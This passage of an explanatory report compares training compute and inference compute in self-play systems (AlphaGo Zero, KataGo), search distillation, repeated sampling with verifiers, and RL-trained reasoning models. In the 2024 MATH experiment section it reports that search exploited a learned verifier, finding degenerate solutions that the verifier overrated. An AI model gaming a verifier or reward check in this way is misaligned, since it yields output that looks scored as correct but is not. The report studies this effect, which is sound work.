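Even the test games took about 20 times as much compute as the updates. The shares do not depend on the size of the network, which affects every row equally, and they depend little on game length. If games averaged only 100 moves, updates would still account for 0.5% of the three-day run. The totals are less certain. The 40-day run, for example, skipped some evaluations of positions it had already reached by a different order of moves.

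Anthony and colleagues used about 100,000 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero, but they likewise spent most of their running time creating expert moves. For such a loop, the computation used to generate data makes up nearly all of the price ratio's numerator.

### KataGo: the same loop for a fiftieth of the compute

Since generating games takes so much compute, a method that learns more from each game can save a lot of it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which also started from random play. Wu compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had taken about 74 GPU-years to train. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, a reduction by a factor of about 50. Wu found about the same factor when he counted the evaluations made in self-play and adjusted for network size.

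One of KataGo's changes resolves a conflict over how much to search. Value predictions benefit from many quick games, because each game gives only one result to learn from, but move probabilities need deep searches, because a shallow search rarely departs from the moves the network already rates highest. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a random quarter of its turns, with up to 1,000 simulations for most of the run, and a quick search of up to 200 on the others. It trained only on the turns with a full search. It averaged at most 400 simulations per move, compared with 1,600 for ELF OpenGo.

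Wu then removed techniques one at a time in two-day runs and measured how much longer training would take to reach the same strength without each of them:

| Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Mixing full and quick searches | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25 |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
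| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Also predicting the final score and who owns each intersection | 1.65 |
| Inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55 |

Predicting who owns each intersection helps because a wrong prediction about one corner gives a hint of where a lost game went wrong, which the loss alone does not. The inputs specific to Go include marks for "ladders", sequences of moves to capture stones that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

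The six factors multiply to about 9, not 50. Wu thought this product was too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributed some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. KataGo also started with a network that used about 1/24 as much compute per evaluation as its final one, and switched to larger networks as it improved.

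The first four techniques are not specific to Go and account for a factor of about 3.6, but they may not save as much elsewhere. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which drew on KataGo's methods, warns that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between chess and Go. Costs in Go have fallen further. Jang said that a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took DeepMind a team of scientists and millions of dollars.

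### How much search a network can store

AlphaGo Zero's network and search improved together, so it is hard to tell how much of a given search a network can learn to reproduce. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this in chess with a fixed teacher, the search-based engine Stockfish 16. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the best prediction, without looking further ahead.

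The result reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memory cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that the training data did not contain. Against other programs the network did less well:

| Player | Elo in a tournament of programs |
|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's judgements | 2,299 |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | 2,711 |
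| AlphaZero's value network, no search | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network, no search | 2,418 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,858 |

The network remained 412 points behind its teacher, Stockfish, a gap that corresponds to scoring about 9% against it. It solved 95.4% of chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (95.6%), but was 171 points weaker than AlphaZero over whole games, where one tactical slip can undo many good moves. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap to Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained through self-play like AlphaZero, did better without search than their network, although its developers had also tailored it to chess.

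The network still needed a lot of compute when it played without search. Each prediction processes 79 tokens and takes about 4.3 × 10^10 FLOP, so a turn with about 30 legal moves takes 1.3 × 10^12. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters. If it applies each one at all 64 squares, 400 simulations take about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP. The two programs used similar amounts of compute per move, and AlphaZero, which searched, was stronger. A better design can use much less compute. BT4, a newer Leela network, plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, which take one evaluation per turn, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

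Training also took far more compute than generating the data, the reverse of AlphaGo Zero. Ruoss and colleagues trained for 10 million steps on 4,096 judgements each, which comes to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule. If Stockfish's processor performed 10^11 operations a second, generating the data took about 8 × 10^19 operations, less than 2% as much. Stockfish was built to run fast on ordinary processors, while AlphaGo Zero had to run a large network 1,600 times for each position it stored. The compute needed to turn search into training data therefore depends heavily on the program doing the search.

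### Why the loop worked, and why it levelled off

As in Hex, exact rules let the search look ahead without error. Scoring was exact too, because AlphaGo Zero trained under rules that a computer can apply without judgement, whereas people settle a game of Go by agreeing on which stones are dead.

Each game ended with a definite winner, which gave the training loop an external check. Without one, the network could learn to predict the search while the search relied on the network, and both could drift into the same mistakes. A commenter on Christiano's post made this point, noting that someone eventually wins even if both sides play badly. Amplification for general tasks often lacks such a check. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used no external reward and built its training signal from the answers to easier subproblems. Developers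 who apply the loop to language models have mostly looked for tasks where a program can check the answer.

Self-play also supplied an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results are of little use for learning which positions were better. Against an equal, either side can win, which makes the results more useful, and the opponent improves at the same pace. However, the program mostly sees positions that its own style of play produces. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and they succeeded.

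Ord attributes AlphaGo Zero's plateau to the network, which after 40 days could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own searches. The ratings fit this explanation, since search was still adding 2,130 points. The network had plenty left to learn but was limited by how closely it could match the search. A network of fixed size that evaluates each position once cannot reproduce everything that search finds through thousands of evaluations.

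That limit applied only to one network and one training run. KataGo's later networks trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as many as the version that overtook ELF OpenGo, and became stronger. They still fall short of perfect play, since the best model in Jang's *AutoGo*, a 2026 code project, wins 77% of its games against KataGo's latest stable release.

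## Extra sampling and search on mathematics problems

A language model working on a mathematics problem searches over text instead of the legal moves of a board game. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it can write many different solutions to one problem, but it usually gets no feedback on which are right. In Go, the rules determine who won, but solutions to a mathematics problem have to be judged by a verifier, which is a program or model that evaluates answers.

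### Three ways to use more inference

The simplest method is best-of-N sampling. The model writes N complete solutions independently, the verifier scores them, and the system submits the one with the highest score. A common variant adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and submits the answer with the highest total. Without a verifier, the system can take a majority vote and submit the most common answer.

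In sequential revision, a model is given its earlier attempts and tries to improve on them. Asking an ordinary model to correct itself achieves little on reasoning problems, so Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, fine-tuned one to revise its answers. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and built examples in which up to four wrong solutions came before a right one. They preferred wrong solutions that resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit rather than start again. The model kept improving its answers past the four revisions it had trained on, but it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The system therefore chose the best answer from the whole chain of revisions instead of taking the last.

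The third method searches step by step, using a verifier that judges unfinished solutions. This verifier, called a process reward model, estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer, much as AlphaGo Zero's value estimates who will win. Beam search uses it as follows:

1. The model writes N candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores each one.
3. The system keeps the best N/M and discards the rest.
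4. The model writes M continuations of each survivor, which brings the number back to N, and the process returns to step 2.

When the solutions are complete, the system chooses among them as in best-of-N. In lookahead search, the model also simulates up to k further steps before the verifier scores a step, so the search takes k + 1 times as much compute.

Snell and colleagues first trained a verifier on the 800,000 human-judged reasoning steps mentioned earlier, but it was easy to exploit, probably because GPT-4 had written those steps and their own model wrote differently. They then trained a verifier without human labels, by having the model finish each partial solution many times and recording how often it reached the correct answer.

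### The 2024 reference experiment

Snell and colleagues ran PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 test questions from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. They sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model was right.

Beam search did best on small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell below best-of-N. Lookahead search, the most thorough method, generally did worst for a given budget. This is probably because a stronger search is also better at finding text that the verifier overrates. Some of the chosen solutions ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others were only one or two steps long.

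The best method depended on how difficult the question was. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew. In the third and fourth groups, it consistently beat best-of-N, and in the hardest group no method made much progress. For easy questions, revision worked best when the whole budget went into one long chain, while harder questions needed a mix of separate chains and revisions within each.

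Choosing the method according to each question's difficulty matched or nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This saving doesn't count the 2,048 samples used to measure each question's difficulty, which is eight times the largest search budget. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with far less compute.

### How much search the saved training can pay for

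Snell and colleagues then compared the small model, given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. Both options used the same total compute.

Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on D_pre tokens and writes D_inf tokens of answers over its lifetime. Its total compute is 6N·D_pre + 2N·D_inf. A model M times as large, with the same training data and the same length of answers, uses M times as much for both. If the developer keeps the small model and multiplies its inference by k, the totals match when

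6N·D_pre + k·2N·D_inf = M(6N·D_pre + 2N·D_inf)

Writing R for D_inf/D_pre, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, and solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term, M, is the extra compute that the larger model needs for each answer. The second is the training compute that the developer saved, spread over all the answers. The 3 appears because a token takes three times as much compute in training as at inference. For M = 14, the formula gives:

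| R | Answer tokens, if the model trained on 15 trillion | Inference available to the small model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.4 trillion | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 12 trillion | 63 times |
| 22 | 330 trillion | 16 times |

When R is small, the compute saved on training is divided among few answers, so each can get a lot of search. Snell and colleagues note that self-improvement pipelines typically have a small R because they generate far fewer tokens than the model saw in pretraining. For example, if a pipeline needs a 1,000-token solution to each of a million problems and its model trained on 15 trillion tokens, R is about 0.00007. The pipeline could write about 585,000 attempts at every problem before it used as much compute as the larger model. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to play games partly because it had no pretraining stage.

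The formula also shows what exchange rate between training and inference compute would let search match a larger model. At Epoch AI's rate of about 1, a model with 14 times less training needs 14 times the larger model's inference compute to match it, which is 14 × 14 = 196 times its own usual amount. It would then do better than the larger model at R = 0.16, where it has 258 times its usual amount, and worse at R = 0.79 or 22. The measured results did not follow a single rate. Extra inference remained the better choice on easy questions even as R rose, but it helped very little on the hardest questions, where pretraining was the better use of compute.

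Probability explains much of this difference. If one attempt is right with probability p, then the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Chance that one attempt is right | 16 attempts | 63 attempts | 258 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 23% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

Extra sampling can help a model solve a problem if it occasionally finds the right approach, but does almost nothing if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. A larger model may raise p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

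The comparison favoured search in some ways. Snell and colleagues used the correct answers to sort questions by difficulty, and their budgets counted sampled solutions but not the verifier's compute. They also made the larger model bigger without giving it more data. Under the compute-optimal rule, a model trained with 14 times the compute would have about 3.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the data, so each answer would take only 3.7 times the compute. The formula then becomes √M + 3(M − 1)/R, and the three multiples fall to 247, 53 and 5.5. This hardly affects a self-improvement pipeline, but it removes two thirds of the search available to a heavily used service.

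The test itself is now nearly exhausted. By early 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on the same 500 questions, according to Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*

### Repeated sampling and coverage

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took plain sampling much further, to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, also called pass@k for k attempts.

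Coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew from one to 10,000. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, which is all but two of the 128 problems. However, the Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, solved none of the problems in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts.

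On most tasks, a simple formula fitted the curves well:

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants, both negative, so that coverage approaches 100% as k grows. Within a family of models, the curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in how far along they started. Moving from one level of coverage to another therefore took about the same multiple of attempts for a small model as for a large one.

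Brown and colleagues also compared models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute. The smaller model had higher coverage on MATH, on school mathematics problems and on formal proofs, because it could make more attempts. On programming contests, the larger model almost always did better.

Training and sampling can replace each other at a given score, but each also increases the gains from the other. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested Pythia models on 256 mathematics problems across five orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, and found that the exponent on compute rises from about 0.15 with one attempt to about 0.3 with 10,000. Ten times more compute divides a quantity by 1.4 if the exponent is 0.15, and by 2 if it is 0.3.

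### Training a model in order to sample from it

Snell and colleagues took their models as given. Roberts and colleagues asked what model a developer should train if they already know that they will sample from it many times. Their paper, from April 2026, chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together. One of their two formulas adds a term for sampling to the Chinchilla law:

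L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L measures how far the model is from certain success within k attempts, so lower is better, and the other letters are fitted constants. With a fixed inference budget, halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts it can make. The other formula predicts pass@k directly from an estimate of how much the chance of success varies between questions. Both formulas support the earlier advice to overtrain smaller models.

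To check the predictions, they trained 21 such models and compared the best with the best Chinchilla-style models. All had the same training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and the same inference budget:

| Task | Best small, long-trained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
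| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |
| Easy science questions | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The budget allowed 27 attempts from the 37-million-parameter model and one from the 901-million-parameter model. The smaller model would have trained on about 115 billion tokens, roughly 3,100 per parameter, compared with the usual 20. The long-trained models did better on all eight tasks. They still led after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training sets, although their lead on one set of science questions narrowed to 66.8% against 57.6%.

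The gain comes from dividing the same training compute differently, so a developer who planned for sampling from the start would have a stronger baseline than the models in Snell's experiment. But the evidence comes from very small models on tasks much easier than competition mathematics. The first formula also implies that sampling cannot make up for everything a small model lacks, because L approaches E + A/N^α + B/D^β as k grows. In addition, pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if the system cannot tell which one.

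### Picking out the right answer

That assumption fails badly for mathematics with ordinary written answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage reached 98.44% when it went from 100 to 10,000 attempts, but the best selection method that Brown and colleagues tried improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three methods they tested (majority voting, a model trained to score answers, and a combination of the two) levelled off at around 100 attempts. Majority voting has to level off because more samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, and an answer that appears in one attempt out of a thousand never wins the vote.

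Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems that had ended in the right answer and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. The correct attempts were therefore not just lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so formal proofs avoid the problem and every gain in coverage is usable. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues raised the share of bugs that one model repaired from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, but for 11.3% of the problems the tests could give different results on the same code.

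A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on accuracy, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out. Suppose a system samples until the verifier accepts an answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, then the chance that an accepted answer is right is

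p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This limit on accuracy does not depend on the number of attempts. With p = 10% and f = 5%, accuracy cannot exceed 69%, and with p = 1% it cannot exceed 17%. On two programming benchmarks with limited tests, Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models had higher rates of false positives, and that no amount of sampling from them could match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

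Davidson and colleagues describe an early use of a verifier to select answers. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and the verifier, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, judged them to select one. This system beat a 175-billion-parameter version fine-tuned on the same problems, which gives a CEG above 26. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer took 200 times the usual inference compute, evidently because the verifier also had to read all 100 solutions.

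Both versions trained on 300 billion tokens, so M in the matching formula is 26, and 26 + 75/R equals 200 when R is about 0.43. At 200 tokens per solution, the small model with its verifier would have used less total compute for up to about 650 million answers.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison between small and large models using newer open models. Llama-3.2-3B, with search, scored 75.6% on the 500 MATH questions, while a 405-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.4% in one attempt. On a harder set, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the scores were 30.0% and 23.3%, a difference of two questions out of 30. Training the larger model took about 225 times as much compute as training the smaller one.

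The study also reports less inference compute for the small model, 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP against 4.3 × 10^17 for the large one, but the small model's figure appears to count only the text that model wrote. The study's verifiers had up to 72 billion parameters. A verifier of that size takes 24 times as much compute to read a token as the small model takes to write it. Counting this would raise the small model's total to about 18 times the large model's. The saving in training compute would still outweigh the extra inference compute in a single test, but not in a service with many users.

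The gain also shrank as models improved. On the MATH questions, search raised a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters from 31.6% to 76.4%, and one with 72 billion from 83.8% to 91.8%. Verifiers also transferred poorly between models. Several did worse than a majority vote when they guided a model other than the one whose solutions they were trained on, and one favoured short answers even when they were wrong. A CEG for search therefore applies only to a particular pairing of model and verifier.

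### Sampling from current models

Models trained to reason at length before answering are much more accurate on a single attempt, but choosing among their attempts is still difficult. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) published 1,403,520 sampled attempts in August with *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. They distinguish extending one line of reasoning, sampling complete answers and searching over partial ones, and argue that using a single "budget" for all three hides differences in the resources they use and how they fail. They measured the sampling of complete answers.

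In one experiment, 20 model configurations each made 80 attempts at 120 competition problems. The median configuration solved 56.5% with one attempt, and at least one of its 80 attempts was right on 82.1%. It was right every time on only 15%. The most accurate configuration, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, had these results:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.6% |
| Most common of 80 answers | 78.3% |
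| Answer with the highest average token probability, out of 80 | 65.8% |
| Any of 80 attempts right | 91.7% |

Voting thus gained less than three of a possible 16 percentage points, using 80 times as much inference. Choosing the answer in which the model had the most confidence was worse than picking one attempt at random.

Hariri and colleagues then tried a stronger verifier on 186 problems from competitions in 2025 and 2026. The Qwen3.6 model read each solution without seeing the correct answer and graded its understanding of the problem, its reasoning and the support for its conclusion. The solutions came from Qwen3.6 itself and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort:

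| Source of the 80 attempts | Any attempt right | Chosen attempt right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 |

These gaps are far smaller than the 57 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2024, though the problems, models and numbers of attempts all differ. The verifier was also worse at judging solutions from its own model, Qwen. Given one right and one wrong solution, it would score the right one higher about 88% of the time when gpt-oss wrote them and 74% of the time when Qwen did. This may not hold generally, since the comparison covers only two model families, but it matters for loops in which a model selects its own answers for further training.

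Hariri and colleagues did not include the verifier's compute in their comparison of sample sizes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted selection against the budget in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, which tested five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and agent work. The gain depended on the subject, the selection rule and what the system did when selection failed. In programming, running candidates on the examples published with each problem raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500 and cut costs by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. A separate change, submitting an existing candidate whenever the judging step broke down, added 61 correct submissions at no extra cost.

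## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning and longer thinking

A reasoning model uses more inference within a single answer, whereas repeated sampling uses it to produce many separate solutions. Before replying, the model writes a long chain of reasoning in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers call this text "thinking" and count it in output tokens. OpenAI announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Such models do better partly because of extra training and partly because they use more inference on each question. The developer pays for the training once and for the thinking at every use, so it matters how much each contributes.

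### How the training works

The training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version, which repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 48 mathematics problems with known answers.
2. Have the model write 16 solutions to each, with the reasoning first and the answer last.
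3. Check each final answer by program and give the solution a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Subtract from each reward the average for the same problem.
5. Adjust the parameters so that the text of above-average solutions becomes more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It learns only from problems it solves some of the time, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from playing an equal. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

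The reward depends only on the final answer, and nobody shows the model how to reason well. But checking a result or trying a second method makes a right answer more likely, so training makes the model do both more often, and both take many tokens. The average answer from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training.

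A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to generate a token and about 6N to train on it. If the model trains once on each solution it generates, inference takes about a quarter of the compute. In AlphaGo Zero, inference took over 99%, because the search ran the network 1,600 times for every move. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues.

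### A compute-equivalent gain of about 10

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against training compute for one developer's ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then used the curve to find how much training compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the training compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model probably came from.

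On GPQA Diamond, o1 had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on the hardest MATH problems and on a mock AIME. They also repeated it for other OpenAI models and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

That figure depends on several assumptions. The pairs of models are guesses, since o3, o1's successor, may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 may include improvements unrelated to reasoning. The fitted curve also ignores progress in pretraining methods. Newer ordinary models were trained with better methods as well as more compute, so the curve attributes too much of their improvement to compute, and the true CEG may be higher. The curve was also fitted to only a few models, and some may have been trained on the test questions.

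Reasoning helped on most of the other benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, usually by more than five percentage points. About 10% showed essentially no gain. For example, reasoning models did little better at guessing a photograph's location or writing fiction. Ho and Berg warn that benchmarks favour closed questions with checkable answers, the kind that reasoning models train on.

The reasoning training used little compute for its effect. Ho and Berg thought that the reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones. With a CEG of 10, ordinary training would have needed 900% more compute for the same gain, so the ratio of the two increases is below 0.2/9, or 0.022. At R1-Zero's share of 3.75%, it would be 0.004. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an example in round numbers, in which $20 million of pretraining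 and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. It argues that this is how GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute.

These ratios leave out the compute used for extra thinking. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples ordinarily gives answers of 1,000 tokens, and thinking makes them 30 times as long. Each answer then takes 6 × 10^15 FLOP. A model with ten times the training compute would need only about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP per answer, but its training would take an additional 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the two models are equally good, the thinking model uses less total compute for the first 15 billion answers and more after that.

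### Separating training from thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lets the user turn thinking off, which offers a way to separate the gains from training and from thinking. Ho and Berg found that the two contributed about equally. If the total CEG is 10, each multiplies effective compute by about 3.2. But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from longer answers.

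Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrected for this using the same data. Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far Claude 3.5 fell below it at its own length. That gap is the gain from training at equal inference:

| Test | Total gain in points | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
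|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5's. The mock AIME figure is the least reliable because Claude 3.5 scored near zero, where a straight-line trend cannot hold. Ord found that training still accounted for the smaller share of the gain with a curved line. The split covers only one pair of models, and it does not mean that Claude 3.5 could have made the larger share of the gain without the training, since the longer answers came from a model that had learned to write them.

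### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates how much a further increase would help, using two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. One chart plots AIME scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots them against the compute used for thinking. Each covers about two orders of magnitude of compute.

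With 100 times the inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. A later chart from the launch of o3 covers four OOMs of reinforcement learning, over which the score went from about 26% to 88%. The last two columns below calculate how much more compute each trend would need to go from 20% to 80%, first on a straight line and then on an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0% and 100%:

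| Chart | Points per OOM | Compute multiple, straight line | Compute multiple, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, thinking | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 16.5 | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 7,400 | 4,500 |

Ord rounds the slope for reinforcement learning to half the slope for inference, so a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. The charts support a range of roughly 4,000 to 11,000 for the second figure. At half the slope, ten times the reinforcement learning compute gives the same gain as about three times the inference compute.

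Ord checked the rule against later models. Training o3 took about ten times as much reinforcement learning as training o1, and it matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on two benchmarks. This check is weaker because Ord inferred that GPT-5 used ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and because released models also differ in ways unrelated to reinforcement learning.

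Ord connects the shallow slope with how little a model learns from each reward, which is less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as in pretraining. But a constant inefficiency would only shift the curve along the compute axis, without changing its slope. Answers that get longer during training can explain a change of slope. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the growth in answer length alone halves the slope.

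Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started so small. Going from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% raises the total by only about 9%. Judging by a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, its reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, since (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps after GPT-5 that would need little extra compute, and estimated that a gain the size of a GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Most further progress from this method would then have to come from longer thinking, which raises the cost of each answer.

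### Replies to Ord

In February 2026 Epoch AI replied that the evidence is thin because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version from November 2025, had partly answered this by reproducing a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the two orders of magnitude. The evidence is still limited to a few points, one developer and one kind of test.

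The reply also pointed out that the slope depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If OpenAI had since doubled its slope while the slope for thinking stayed the same, 100 times the reinforcement learning would help about as much as 100 times the inference, and Ord's penalty would disappear. The Khatri experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show that the slope can change but don't establish OpenAI's slope.

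Epoch AI argued that longer thinking does not stay expensive. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about a factor of three in eight months. This helps people who want last year's capability more than it helps developers who want the best current one, since each new gain may start with another large inference bill.

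Epoch AI agrees with Ord that adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning, where a model can solve the task at all with more inference. It suggests the returns to inference may be even better than indicated by Ord's figures, which mostly leave out methods such as best-of-N sampling.

Another objection is that a model without reinforcement learning cannot use the extra inference. An ordinary model told to keep writing soon stops improving, and reinforcement learning moves the point at which it stops. Ord similarly says that the training let models make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. His rule therefore describes small changes to a model that already reasons well, and cannot be used to value the training as a whole. Read literally, it implies that a model with 10,000 times less reinforcement learning would catch up if it could think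 for 100 times as long, but the extra thinking has little value without the training. An ordinary model can use more inference by sampling many solutions, but it then needs a verifier to choose among them.

### Controlled studies of reinforcement learning

Public experiments vary the amount of reinforcement learning while holding the starting model fixed, which OpenAI's charts of finished models cannot do. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. The share of correct solutions followed

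R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, a tenth of C_mid gives 9% of the gain, C_mid gives 50%, ten times C_mid gives 91% and a hundred times gives 99%. Ord's straight lines fit the middle of such a curve and would fail near the top.

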